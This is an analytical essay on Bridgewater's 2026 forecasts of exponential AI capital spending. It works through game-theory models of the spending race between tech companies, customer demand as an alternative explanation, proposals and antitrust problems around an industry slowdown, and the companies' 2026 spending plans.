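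Bridgewater also asked how much bad investment the boom would produce and who would bear the losses. It assumed that some projects would be uneconomic even if AI succeeded. If a company with large profits elsewhere writes off a $20 billion data center, its shareholders have a bad year. If a startup borrowed the $20 billion to build it, the startup goes bankrupt and its lenders lose money too. The second loss does more damage, so the share of the boom that weaker companies finance with debt matters as much as the total.

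It was also unclear who would benefit. A small group might capture most of the gains while workers bore most of the losses, which would make the backlash worse. But even the companies that won the race might not keep their gains. Governments could use antitrust law against them, or the rivalry that the co-CIOs expected to increase spending could also push down prices, which would reduce the return on that spending and give customers most of the benefit.

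### The advice to investors

The letter forecast exponential growth in AI spending, but its investment advice was restrained. The co-CIOs saw "an OK environment" for assets in most economies and recommended diversification and agility.

The co-CIOs objected mainly to portfolios weighted by *market capitalization*, the total value of a company's shares. Index funds weighted this way put the most money into the most valuable companies. After years of rising American share prices, most of the risk in such a global portfolio is in the United States. The co-CIOs thought the outlook for a diversified mix of assets was similar across regions, so they saw little reason to take so much more risk in one country than in the others.

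Clients objected that they would miss out on AI if they moved money out of the United States. The co-CIOs agreed that this was a real concern and suggested that investors start with a mix spread across countries, then deliberately add AI investments. That way, investors decide how much to bet on AI instead of accepting whatever share market enthusiasm has produced in an index fund. On the call, Prince said that some investors had too much invested in technology, while others, particularly those with a lot of private assets, had too little.

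Prince also recommended diversifying across currencies, and said that a balanced currency exposure had earned 200 basis points more over the previous year than one concentrated in dollars. That comparison covers a single year in which the dollar was weak, so it is little help in predicting the next year's results.

The co-CIOs also preferred equities to bonds. They expected growth to accelerate, which would help profits, and inflation and heavy borrowing to push up *yields*, the returns that buyers demand on bonds. When yields rise, existing bonds lose value. A ten-year bond that pays $4 a year and returns $100 at the end is worth $100 at a yield of 4%, but about $92 at 5%. Jensen had warned more bluntly, in a press article that Bridgewater summarized on its website, that 2026 could be a "dangerous year for interest rates".

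This preference was a change from November, when the firm had favored balance across assets. It only partly fits the rest of the argument, because if policy did produce a bubble that burst, shares would probably fall much further than bonds. That is presumably why the co-CIOs combined the preference with so much advice about spreading risk.

The advice also suits Bridgewater's business. Bridgewater listed five ways to make a portfolio more resilient in its April presentation. The last was "alpha", the return a manager earns through skill rather than by holding the market, which is what hedge funds charge for.

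### How the press reported it

Reuters and Bloomberg published almost opposite stories about the same letter. Saini opened with the exponential growth of AI spending and mentioned inflation and the risk of a bubble only at the end. At least one outlet reprinted the story under a stronger headline about the economy already being reshaped, and added a line about the AI race changing employment patterns.

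Bloomberg led with government debt. Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater favours equities over bonds amid inflation and fiscal spending risks*, based on Bloomberg's report, hardly mentions AI except as a cause of inflation and higher profits. Deep News' *Bridgewater Co-CIOs Exercise Caution on Bond Market, Cite Fiscal and Inflation Risks*, published on 27 January, has the same focus.

Bloomberg's emphasis was closer to the letter's own. The forecast of exponential growth in AI capex is one of thirteen points in the highlights, and most of the others are about risks or how to prepare for them. Reuters reported the letter accurately, and the forecast was arguably the newest part, but people who read only the Reuters headline would have thought the co-CIOs were more enthusiastic than they were. In November the coverage had stressed the risks instead. Hedgeweek's *Investors are underpricing risks behind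 AI-fuelled equity rally, warn Bridgewater CIOs* began with the dangers to shareholders, although Bridgewater had been forecasting a capex boom for more than a year.

Market Realist's *Bridgewater CIOs warn AI spending wave could have a major effect* (2026) later repeated the Reuters quotations. It also cited Prajakta Bhide, an economist at the research firm MRB Partners, who argued that consumer spending contributed more to US growth in 2025 than AI capital spending did, partly because so much AI equipment is imported.

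HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater CIOs Warn* says that AI capex supports employment while other parts of the economy slow, which is nearly the reverse of what the co-CIOs wrote. The article also attributes to Bridgewater's leadership a remark that AI is one of the largest coordinated investment efforts in modern history, but the highlights contain no such remark.

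## The argument that rivals must match each other's spending

The co-CIOs base their argument that AI companies must match each other's spending on what Bridgewater, in the highlights, calls "straightforward game-theoretic calculations", but they did not show them. The calculations are easy to supply, but their results depend heavily on the assumptions.

### A two-company example

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Suppose two companies, Acme and Zenith, are competing to build the best AI, and the winner gets a prize worth $5 trillion. Each can keep its spending the same or accelerate by spending an extra $50 billion. If both do the same thing, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, its chance rises to 52% and the other's drops to 48%. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Bridgewater.

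A company's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the prize, minus any extra spending. If Acme alone accelerates, its expected payoff is 52% of $5 trillion, or $2,600 billion, minus $50 billion, which leaves $2,550 billion. The table lists the payoffs in billions of dollars, with Acme's first.

| | Zenith holds | Zenith accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Acme holds** | 2,500 / 2,500 | 2,400 / 2,550 |
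| **Acme accelerates** | 2,550 / 2,400 | 2,450 / 2,450 |

If Zenith holds, Acme gets $2,550 billion by accelerating and $2,500 billion by holding. If Zenith accelerates, Acme gets $2,450 billion by accelerating and $2,400 billion by holding. Acme is $50 billion better off accelerating in both cases, and so is Zenith. So they both accelerate, and each ends up with the same 50% chance as before and $50 billion less. Both would have preferred that neither accelerate. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

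The example doesn't quite match what the co-CIOs wrote, which was that one company's decision to spend more compels the others to follow. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by accelerating even if its rival holds. Their wording better fits a game in which falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. Suppose a lead adds only half a percentage point to Acme's chance of winning, but a lag still lowers it by two points, with the difference going to some third company. Acme would spend $50 billion to avoid losing $100 billion but not to gain $25 billion, so it holds if it expects Zenith to hold and accelerates if it expects Zenith to accelerate. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both companies can keep holding as long as each trusts the other to do so, but a rumor about a rival's new data center could be enough to end that restraint.

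### When matching pays

In the simple version of the game, it is worth matching a rival's spending if

Δp × V > c

where Δp is the gain in the chance of winning, V is the prize and c is the extra cost. In the table, two percentage points of $5 trillion is $100 billion, which is more than $50 billion. With the same prize and cost, any gain above one percentage point is enough. An executive who believes in a prize that large should therefore pay a great deal for a very small advantage, which is presumably why the co-CIOs thought the calculation was straightforward.

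But V is the difference between winning and losing, which may be much smaller than the total value of AI. If the winner gets $5 trillion and the runner-up gets $4.5 trillion, V is only $500 billion. Two percentage points of that is $10 billion, and Acme should not spend $50 billion to get it.

Being a few months late might also have little effect on who wins. Suppose V is $5 trillion again, but accelerating alone adds only half a percentage point to a company's chance of winning and takes the same from its rival's. If Zenith holds, Acme gets $2,475 billion by accelerating and $2,500 billion by holding. If Zenith accelerates, Acme gets $2,450 billion by accelerating and $2,475 billion by holding. Each company does better by holding whatever the other does, so the race ends without any agreement.

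The argument holds only if a lead of a few months is worth a lot. The internet companies that led in 1998 gained little by being early. As the co-CIOs pointed out in April 2025, many of the eventual winners were tiny or did not exist that year. The best reason to think AI is different is that it may speed up AI research. If a better model helps its developer build the next one sooner, a lead of three months could grow to six and then twelve. But the lead shrinks if rivals can copy the developer's methods or hire its staff.

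The cost c is also less than the amount spent, because a data center is still useful to a company that loses the race. If Acme could recover $30 billion of its $50 billion by renting out the extra capacity, c would be $20 billion, and a gain of 0.4 percentage points would be enough to justify building. If it could recover the full $50 billion, it should build the data centers whatever Zenith did.

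### Why matching does not by itself produce exponential growth

Suppose Acme and Zenith each spend $100 billion a year, and each copies what the other spent the year before. Their spending never changes. If Acme permanently raises its budget to $120 billion and Zenith copies it, both stay at $120 billion. Matching produces only a single increase in this example, whereas Bridgewater forecast exponential growth.

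Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and pacifist, worked out between the world wars when a rivalry does get out of control. Richardson was interested in military budgets, but the equations apply to any two rivals. In a simplified version, in which both sides have the same constants, they are

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

where x and y are the two sides' spending and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which it changes. The constant k measures how strongly each side reacts to the other's spending. The constant a measures restraint, meaning how strongly the burden of its own spending holds each side back. The constant g covers all the reasons to spend that have nothing to do with the rival.

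If both sides start at the same level, each one's spending changes by (k − a)x + g per year. Taking g as $20 billion and calculating in yearly steps, there are three possible results:

- If restraint is stronger than reaction, spending levels off at g / (a − k). With k at 0.3 and a at 0.5, that is $100 billion.
- If reaction and restraint are equal, spending rises by a fixed $20 billion every year.
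- If reaction is stronger than restraint, spending grows without limit. With k at 0.5 and a at 0.3, it goes from $100 billion to $140 billion, $188 billion and $246 billion, and the growth rate gradually settles at 20% a year.

Rivalry can therefore lead to any of these paths, and the co-CIOs' remark about one company compelling the others is not enough to determine which. Rivalry alone produces exponential growth only if the companies' reactions to each other outweigh their restraint year after year, even as spending grows.

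Restraint in the AI race comes largely from shareholders and lenders, but it has not yet been strong enough to change Alphabet's or Amazon's spending plans. On 28 October 2026 Alphabet announced that its cloud revenue had doubled, and its shares still fell more than 11% in after-hours trading. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes one analyst who thought investors were punishing Alphabet for paying for its build-out with shareholders' money, and another who blamed disappointing growth in search advertising. Alphabet confirmed its plan to raise capex by half in 2027. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's shares also fell, by about 7%, and that it too kept to its spending forecast.

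The scaling laws, under which each better model needs a multiple of the previous model's compute, can make spending grow exponentially, which rivalry alone does not guarantee. Suppose a new generation of models comes out every 18 months and needs three times the compute of the last, while the price of compute halves. Each generation then costs 1.5 times as much as the last, and spending grows by about 31% a year. The argument needs both rivalry, which makes companies afraid to skip a generation, and the scaling laws, which make the next generation cost so much more.

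Even then, matching eventually stops paying if c keeps growing and the other two terms do not. In the example, Acme's advantage is worth $100 billion and costs $50 billion. If the cost grows by 50% a year, it reaches $75 billion after one year and $112.5 billion after two, at which point Acme should drop out. For the race to continue, executives have to expect a larger prize or a larger advantage from each round. A prize like the "fountain of youth" would make V practically infinite and remove this limit on spending. But it would also justify spending any amount on any advantage, so it helps little in predicting how much companies will spend.

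### What executives say

Executives at Alphabet and Meta have said that they consider underinvesting in AI a greater risk than overinvesting. Alphabet chief executive Sundar Pichai said on the company's July 2024 earnings call that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater. Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told the *Access* podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of spending too little was higher.

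Pichai and Zuckerberg gave different reasons. Pichai argued that Alphabet could use the infrastructure for its other businesses if AI demand fell short, which is a claim that c is small. Zuckerberg worried that Meta might build too slowly and be poorly positioned if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrived early, which is a claim that Δp × V is large. Only Zuckerberg's reason is about a race, since Pichai's would apply even to a company with no rivals.

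Both were also talking to audiences that included their own investors, and an executive who has already decided to spend heavily has an incentive to call the alternative reckless. The statements are good evidence that the companies think about underinvestment, but not that anyone worked out the size of the prize or of the advantage.

### Apple, which did not follow

Apple is a counterexample, since it had the cash to match its rivals' spending and mostly chose not to. Its capex was about $12.7 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, according to its annual report, or about 3% of what the four companies spent in calendar 2025. Apple also fell behind by more than a few months. In March 2025 it postponed an improved Siri, and in January 2026 it announced that the new version would rely partly on Google's Gemini models. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay Google about $1 billion a year.

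Apple's sales reached a record $416 billion in the same fiscal year. People buy iPhones for many reasons besides AI, so Apple could be late with AI without losing many customers. Several developers were also competing to supply Apple, so it could rent a good model for far less than building one would cost.

The argument can fairly exclude Apple on the grounds that it was never in the race, but doing so weakens the argument. It would then apply only to companies that have decided to race, not to all of the largest companies, and the forecast would depend on how many companies make that decision, which the game does not explain. Apple's choice may also hurt it later, for example if suppliers of AI models raise their prices or start selling their own devices. And its strategy only works if somebody else keeps building the models.

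The companies that did race have not spent the same amounts either. In October 2026, Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion for the year, and Microsoft about $170 billion. In the September quarter, Microsoft unintentionally spent less than it had forecast. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies, Chittum reported.

### Cheap and open models

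If competitors can catch up quickly and cheaply, the winner gains less. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by only about three months on average.

Microsoft has gone further and built its business around the idea that customers can switch. Microsoft (2026) said on its July earnings call that "every model is substitutable" in the system behind its own products. It said its small programming model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks in Excel, at a significantly lower cost. It also said its security model, with help from other software, did better than Anthropic's much larger Mythos at half the cost. Microsoft wants to sell these models and depend less on OpenAI, so the comparisons are partly advertising, and "the most common tasks" leaves out the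 hard ones, where the best models are worth their price. But if the claims are even roughly right, a company can be behind the leaders and still sell AI at a profit.

But this evidence supports the co-CIOs in one respect. If free models are three months behind the best ones, a developer that falls three months behind has to compete with free models that are about as good as its own. It can still sell its model for convenience or reliability, but it loses most of its pricing power. A delay of a few months could therefore be as bad as the co-CIOs said for a company like Anthropic, which mainly sells access to its models. It would be much less serious for a company like Microsoft, which also rents out the computers that run other companies' models.

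However, Microsoft has not cut back on building data centers. On the same call, it said it had added another gigawatt of capacity that quarter and was on track to roughly double its total in two years. A company that thinks models are interchangeable has little reason to race for the best one, but it still has good reason to build data centers if customers are waiting for them.

### Paying customers as an alternative explanation

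The companies may be spending more simply because customers are paying for what they build. They would then all expand at the same time, as the theory of the race predicts, but they would be responding to demand rather than to each other, just as ice cream sellers all order more stock in June.

The big cloud companies' October 2026 results favor this explanation. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.71 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), citing the company's earnings report. Pichai (2026) told investors on the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that growth had been 82% in the second quarter. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, rose 48%, according to the company's release, *FY27 Q1*. Bishop (2026) notes in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* that Microsoft had never before given Azure's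 quarterly revenue in dollars.

This growth was profitable for Google, at least by accounting measures. Its cloud division's operating profit roughly tripled, from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion. Hood told analysts that Microsoft still had more demand than it could supply, and a company with customers waiting has enough reason to build regardless of what its rivals spend.

Customers have also signed contracts for years ahead. Microsoft's backlog, the revenue it expects from signed contracts, was $677 billion at the end of September, 73% more than a year earlier. Alphabet's was $567.7 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

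Some of the largest customers, however, are themselves competing in AI. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion over about seven to ten years, even if it leaves the capacity unused. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, took these figures from Anthropic's IPO prospectus and calculated that they average about $34 billion a year. Google's part, about $16.5 billion a year, would be roughly 13% of Google Cloud's annualized third-quarter revenue. Google Cloud's chief executive also named AI labs among the buyers of its TPU systems, which are built around Google's own AI chips. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, reports that these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to growth, though most of the revenue came from Google's ordinary cloud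 platform.

Google has a stake in some of its own customers. Rijo found in Alphabet's quarterly filing that Google's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google is a minority owner.

Microsoft's reliance on AI developers looks much greater in its backlog than in its revenue. In July it said that its backlog had grown 84% in a year, but only 25% without OpenAI. The total had risen by about $310 billion to $678 billion, so OpenAI must have accounted for at least 70% of the increase. Yet nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue for the year came from customers other than the developers of the most advanced models. Azure is a better comparison, because cloud revenue includes office software, which has little to do with the AI race. If the developers spent all their money on Azure, they provided around a fifth of Azure's revenue. Most customers were ordinary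 businesses, but a few AI developers had made most of the new long-term commitments. Microsoft's backlog then stayed almost flat between June and September, so new orders that quarter only replaced those it fulfilled.

It also matters where AI developers get the money, because orders paid for entirely with investors' cash would be evidence only of a race. By Sean's account, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter and spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure. Its customers therefore more than covered that bill, though not necessarily its other costs. But the bill had grown by about 77% since the previous quarter, and revenue by only 47%. Anthropic was increasing its spending faster than its sales grew either because it expected more customers or because it wanted better models than its rivals.

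When Jensen and Moriarty predicted an arms race in May 2024, few companies used AI regularly and there was little revenue to justify the investment, so fear and ambition explain the early spending better than demand does. By October 2026 the cloud companies had full data centers and customers waiting, which makes demand a more plausible explanation for the later spending. Customer demand explains Meta's spending less well, since Meta raised its capex to about $72 billion in 2025 without a cloud business to rent out what it built. But Meta could also use its chips to choose which advertisements to show.

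Both explanations are probably true of most of the companies, and both gave reason to expect more spending in 2026. But if customers stopped buying, a company that was only meeting demand would cut its orders, while one that believed in a decisive prize would keep building as long as it could raise the money.

### Could the companies agree to slow down?

In a prisoner's dilemma, both companies would gain from a promise to hold their spending, but each would gain even more by breaking it. Neither has a reason to keep the promise if they play only once, but if they play repeatedly, a company that breaks it can expect its rival to retaliate.

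Suppose Acme and Zenith face the payoffs in the table every year, and each holds until the other accelerates, then accelerates forever. If Acme accelerates first, it gains $50 billion that year and loses $50 billion in every later one. As long as the chance of another round is always at least 50%, the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, so Acme has no reason to accelerate first. Real companies could also detect a rival's acceleration fairly easily, since they publish their capex every quarter.

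But retaliation only works if rivals get another chance to respond. The co-CIOs said some executives expect decisive progress within two or three years, and those executives may think the race will be over before anybody can punish the winner.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Their public support is some of the best evidence for the theory of the race, because people who are only meeting customers' demand have no obvious reason to want everyone to slow down, whereas people in a prisoner's dilemma do. However, a public call commits them to little, and a company that is ahead would benefit from a pause that kept everybody in their current positions.

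The call soon faced a legal challenge under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

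The subscribers face an obstacle because American courts require evidence of an agreement, and companies can say or do the same thing without having made one. But if the companies did sign a pact to slow down, good intentions might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding by engineers, who had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court said that only Congress could decide that competition was harmful. So the companies can safely say that they would like to slow down together, but the enforceable promise they would need to escape the prisoner's dilemma is the step most likely to be illegal.

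If the companies are in an assurance game instead, each one only has to be confident that the others will hold back, and outside inspectors or public reports might be enough for that. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

An agreement among these four leaders might not have reduced capex much anyway. Only Hassabis works for one of the four companies whose spending Bridgewater counts. The leaders were also calling for slower AI development, which could happen without companies building fewer data centers. A developer that trains its next model more slowly can use the spare chips to serve customers, and in October customer demand exceeded what the available chips could serve.

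The companies have also signed contracts that make it expensive to stop. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story published by KSL about the company's prospectus, found that Anthropic cannot cancel most of its big compute deals. By Sean's count, it owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months from the end of September, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If Anthropic slowed down, it would still have to pay for the compute and would have less to sell. Money that a company owes in any case is no longer part of c in the matching condition, so signing a contract makes it cheaper to keep racing. Microsoft's contract is a partial exception, because Anthropic can cancel any portion of the capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

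A law could bind every company in a country without requiring them to trust each other or risk an antitrust suit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much stronger model to help build the next. He opposed a general pause. Such a law would slow the part of the race in which a lead is most likely to grow, but leave companies free to buy as many chips as they liked.

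## February to July 2026: larger spending plans and a shortage of compute

Within ten days of the first press report on the January letter, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon each announced plans to spend far more in 2026 than in 2025. Alphabet's and Amazon's plans were also well above analysts' forecasts.

### The first plans for 2026

On 28 January, Meta (2026) forecast capex of $115 billion to $135 billion. A week later, on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi forecast that the company would spend $175 billion to $185 billion, about twice its capex the previous year. The next day, Amazon (2026) forecast about $200 billion.

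Microsoft gave no figure for the year. It told investors in January only that it had spent $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and expected to spend less in the next one (Microsoft, 2026). Any total for the four companies therefore had to include an estimate for Microsoft.

| Company | Capex in 2025 ($bn) | First plan for 2026 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 132 | about 200 |
| Alphabet | 91 | 175–185 |
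| Meta | 72 | 115–135 |
| Microsoft | about 115 (remainder) | about 145 (remainder) |
| Total (Bridgewater) | 410 | about 650 |

The Microsoft figures are what is left of Bridgewater's totals after subtracting the other three companies, using the middle of each range for 2026.

Jensen gave the $650 billion total in the February letter, which Reuters reported on the 23rd. It is 59% more than the four companies spent in 2025. Bridgewater's number added little new, because Bloomberg's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) had reached the same total on 6 February by adding up the companies' forecasts. Angelo's *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors* (2026), published the same day, used a lower total. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) put the January plans at more than $640 billion, including an estimate of at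 least $140 billion for Microsoft.

Jensen was in effect forecasting that the four companies would again spend more than analysts expected. They had just announced plans that exceeded expectations by a wide margin. Analysts had expected $119.5 billion from Alphabet, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026), and about $150 billion from Amazon, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Falls Most Since August on $200 Billion Spending Vow* (2026). Together, the two companies planned to spend about $110 billion more than that. In December Jensen had written that analysts' capex forecasts had caught up with Bridgewater's projection, so the size of the increase probably surprised Bridgewater too.

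Not all of the $650 billion was for AI. Amazon's plan also covered warehouses, robots and satellites, though its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said most of the money would go to the cloud business.

### Where the money came from

The new spending plans were about as large as the companies' operating cash flow in 2025, which was $165 billion at Alphabet, $140 billion at Amazon and $116 billion at Meta. If Amazon's operating cash flow grew by 20% again, it would reach about $167 billion in 2026, $33 billion less than Amazon planned to spend.

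A company in this position can free up cash for data centers by buying back fewer of its own shares from investors. Jensen wrote that the four companies had cut buybacks even more sharply to fund their plans.

That is only partly right. Meta bought back $26 billion of shares in 2025, down from $30 billion in 2024, but it bought none in the last quarter of either year. The clearer cut came in the second quarter of 2026, when Meta bought none, compared with $10.2 billion a year earlier, according to IT Edge News' *Meta Reports Mixed Q2 2026 Results as AI Investments Pressure Earnings* (2026). Alphabet still spent $5.5 billion on buybacks at the end of 2025. Microsoft raised its payments to shareholders, including dividends, by 32% to $12.7 billion. Amazon's cash flow statement lists no buybacks in 2024 or 2025, so Amazon had none to cut.

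Borrowing is easier to see in the accounts. Meta raised $29.9 billion of long-term debt in the last quarter of 2025, doubling its total to $58.7 billion. Amazon raised $14.9 billion in the same quarter, after raising none in 2024. Meta still had $82 billion in cash and securities, and Alphabet had $127 billion, almost three times its long-term debt. The companies were borrowing before they needed the cash, while lenders were willing.

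Jensen treated fewer buybacks and more borrowing as two ways of drawing on investors' money. A pension fund that sold shares back to Meta in 2024 got cash to invest elsewhere. If Meta keeps the cash instead, the fund has less to put into other companies, even though it hasn't lent Meta anything. Jensen concluded that the build-out was starting to crowd out other spending.

By the second quarter of 2026, two of the companies had much less cash to spare. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's free cash flow fell 91% from a year earlier to $784 million, and S&P Global (2026) reported that Alphabet's fell 74%. Microsoft still had free cash flow of $19.6 billion that quarter and expected it to stay positive for the following fiscal year.

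### The sell-off

Microsoft's shares fell by more than 10% after its January results, and the chip maker AMD's shares also fell by more than 10% after its results. Jensen attributed both falls to small disappointments in the parts of each business most exposed to AI.

Microsoft's results were only slightly disappointing, since Azure's revenue had grown 39%. Keith Weiss, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, told Microsoft's executives that investors were worried because capex was growing faster than expected and Azure was perhaps growing a little slower than expected. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, replied that Azure would have grown by more than 40% if Microsoft had given it all the AI chips that came online in the previous two quarters. Microsoft had kept many of them for its own products and researchers.

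Hood also said that customers had already signed contracts covering most of the AI chips' useful lives. These contracts make the spending safer only if the customers can pay, and OpenAI alone accounted for about 45% of the contracts in Microsoft's backlog.

Shares in software companies, game developers and data providers also fell sharply after Anthropic and Google released new models and products. Investors sold Microsoft because AI might not earn enough, but they sold these companies because AI might be good enough to take their customers. The fall in software shares was therefore not evidence that the technology was disappointing. Both worries can be justified if AI destroys other companies' profits without earning much for the companies that build it.

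Jensen thought damage of this kind was inherent in the boom. Anthropic and OpenAI needed to raise a lot of money before selling shares to the public, and investors would want to see a path to enormous profits. Jensen expected some, if not most, of those profits to come from other companies. The February excerpt does not mention the more optimistic "Model T effect" from 2023, in which cheap AI also creates new customers.

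Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, was more hopeful about software, though he had a commercial interest because Google sells to software companies. An analyst asked whether these companies were about to become a terrible group of customers for Google. Pichai answered that the successful ones were building Google's Gemini models into their products, and that their use of the models had grown strongly.

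Jensen gave three reasons for not reading much into the falls. Large swings in share prices are normal in a technology boom, while investors work out which companies will win. Demand for compute was still growing faster than supply. And the falls were roughly a tenth of the size that would do real economic damage. A crash as bad as the one in 2000 would make shareholders feel poorer and spend less, and would make it harder for companies to raise capital.

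The first reason is weak, because share prices also swing widely at the end of a boom. The other two are better, and the companies' later decisions support Jensen's conclusion. Amazon's shares had their biggest fall in six months after it announced its $200 billion plan, but by July it had raised the plan to $220 billion. It was still unclear how Amazon would respond to a much larger fall.

### Spring: not enough compute

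In their April letter, the co-CIOs said Claude Code had brought the long-awaited "Barnes & Noble moment". Bridgewater also told clients that success had created a new problem, because tools like Claude Code had led to an explosion in demand for *inference*, which means running a trained model to do work for a user.

Agents need much more inference than chatbots. A chatbot can answer a simple question by running the model once, but a programming agent might read twenty files, write some code, test it, find a mistake and try again, running the model at every step. Demand for inference can therefore grow very quickly even if the number of users does not.

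The co-CIOs predicted that the industry would not have enough compute both to meet this demand and to train the next generation of models, so it "will have to be rationed". They thought companies' decisions about who got the compute would shape the next phase of the boom. A developer that gives customers priority over training earns more now, which helps pay for its next model, but it may fall behind on that model. The co-CIOs wrote that the new tools were already producing significant profits, though the public version of the letter contains no figures for those profits.

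Hood had said in January that Microsoft was already rationing new chips, giving them first to its own AI products, such as its Copilot assistants, then to research, and leaving the rest for Azure customers. On its April call, Microsoft (2026) said it expected to be short of capacity until at least the end of the year.

Microsoft had also begun to ration compute by price. From June, it charged customers of GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, by usage, which gives them a reason to save compute that a flat monthly fee does not. In July Microsoft reported that Copilot usage revenue after the change was higher than it had expected. Many customers evidently thought the tool was worth paying for, although revenue can also rise because the same work costs more.

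Spending more could not end the shortage quickly, because land, power and equipment take time to secure. Pichai said in February that Alphabet would probably be short of capacity all year, since the amount available in 2026 depended on what it had built in earlier years.

The shortage also made the build-out more expensive. In February Jensen had expected capex to push up technology equipment prices. In April Microsoft gave its first capex forecast for calendar 2026, roughly $190 billion, and said about $25 billion of it was due to higher component prices. About 13% of the planned spending would therefore add no capacity.

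The April letter also advised moving further from ordinary financial investments than the January letter had. War with Iran had disrupted shipments of oil and other commodities, and the co-CIOs thought countries would now compete for physical supplies much as technology companies competed for chips. They recommended *real assets*, such as commodities, gold and real estate. They thought cash was particularly unattractive because governments with large debts would probably let inflation reduce the value of money before they raised taxes or cut spending.

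### The July letter

By July the co-CIOs thought investors had accepted their forecast. Bridgewater told clients that markets had "caught up to price in the exponential growth in capex" during the second quarter, and estimated that the AI capex boom accounted for about a quarter of global growth.

At such prices, an investor who buys a chip maker's shares may lose money if spending grows by only a fixed amount each year. The co-CIOs therefore saw less upside in the companies that benefit from AI capex than they had a few months earlier. They thought markets had mostly not priced in the harm AI could do to other businesses, so it had become at least as important for investors to check which of their companies AI might ruin as to own the ones building it.

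The co-CIOs also changed their explanation for the spending. In January they emphasized the race between companies. In July they still wrote of an "existential need to invest in AI", but they described the growth in capex as a response to a deficit of compute. This is closer to the view that the companies were building what customers wanted to buy. The "fountain of youth" does not appear in the public version.

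In the July letter, the co-CIOs were more specific about what could stop the boom, naming disappointing scientific progress, government regulation and investors' unwillingness to finance the build-out. Jensen had raised all three in December, but the public version of the January letter left out financing. The July letter was more balanced on regulation than Jensen had been in December. The co-CIOs wrote that rules were important for preventing harm, and that a harmful event would slow the adoption of AI. They also wrote that rules could reduce companies' returns, or make investors too uncertain to fund projects that take years to pay off.

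The co-CIOs thought higher interest rates, a moderate fall in share prices or a dip in consumer demand would probably not stop the spending. In January they had worried mainly that interest rates would stay too low and help produce a bubble. The July highlights contain no warning about a bubble, which is odd, because the firm itself said that much more was now priced into shares than in January. Perhaps the co-CIOs thought their remarks about reduced upside covered it. The public text also omits January's questions about how soon AI would raise productivity and who would bear the losses from bad investments, though the full letter may have discussed them.

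The co-CIOs' other views from the January letter changed little. They still expected the uneven expansion to cause political trouble. They also still advised investors to rely less on the United States, but now admitted more openly that this was difficult. The United States was the center of the AI build-out and had the deepest markets for investors who wanted a large stake in AI. The co-CIOs described China as a special case, with its own substantial AI industry.

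### The plans in July

The companies raised their spending plans during the spring and summer, as Jensen had expected. Alphabet raised its planned spending to $180–190 billion in April and then to $195–205 billion on 22 July, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Ashkenazi said Alphabet still could not get enough capacity. Meta (2026) forecast spending of $130–145 billion. In July, Fitzgerald put the total for the four companies at $720–745 billion.

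The table below uses the middle of each range.

| Company | First plan ($bn) | July plan ($bn) | Change ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | +20 |
| Alphabet | 180 | 200 | +20 |
| Meta | 125 | 137.5 | +12.5 |
| Microsoft | 145 (estimate) | 175 | +30 |
| Total | 650 | 732.5 | +82.5 |

Jensen was right that spending plans would grow, but more than a third of the increase came from Microsoft, whose own forecast had replaced outsiders' guesses. Higher component prices account for much of the difference, so Microsoft may not have decided to build much more between February and July.

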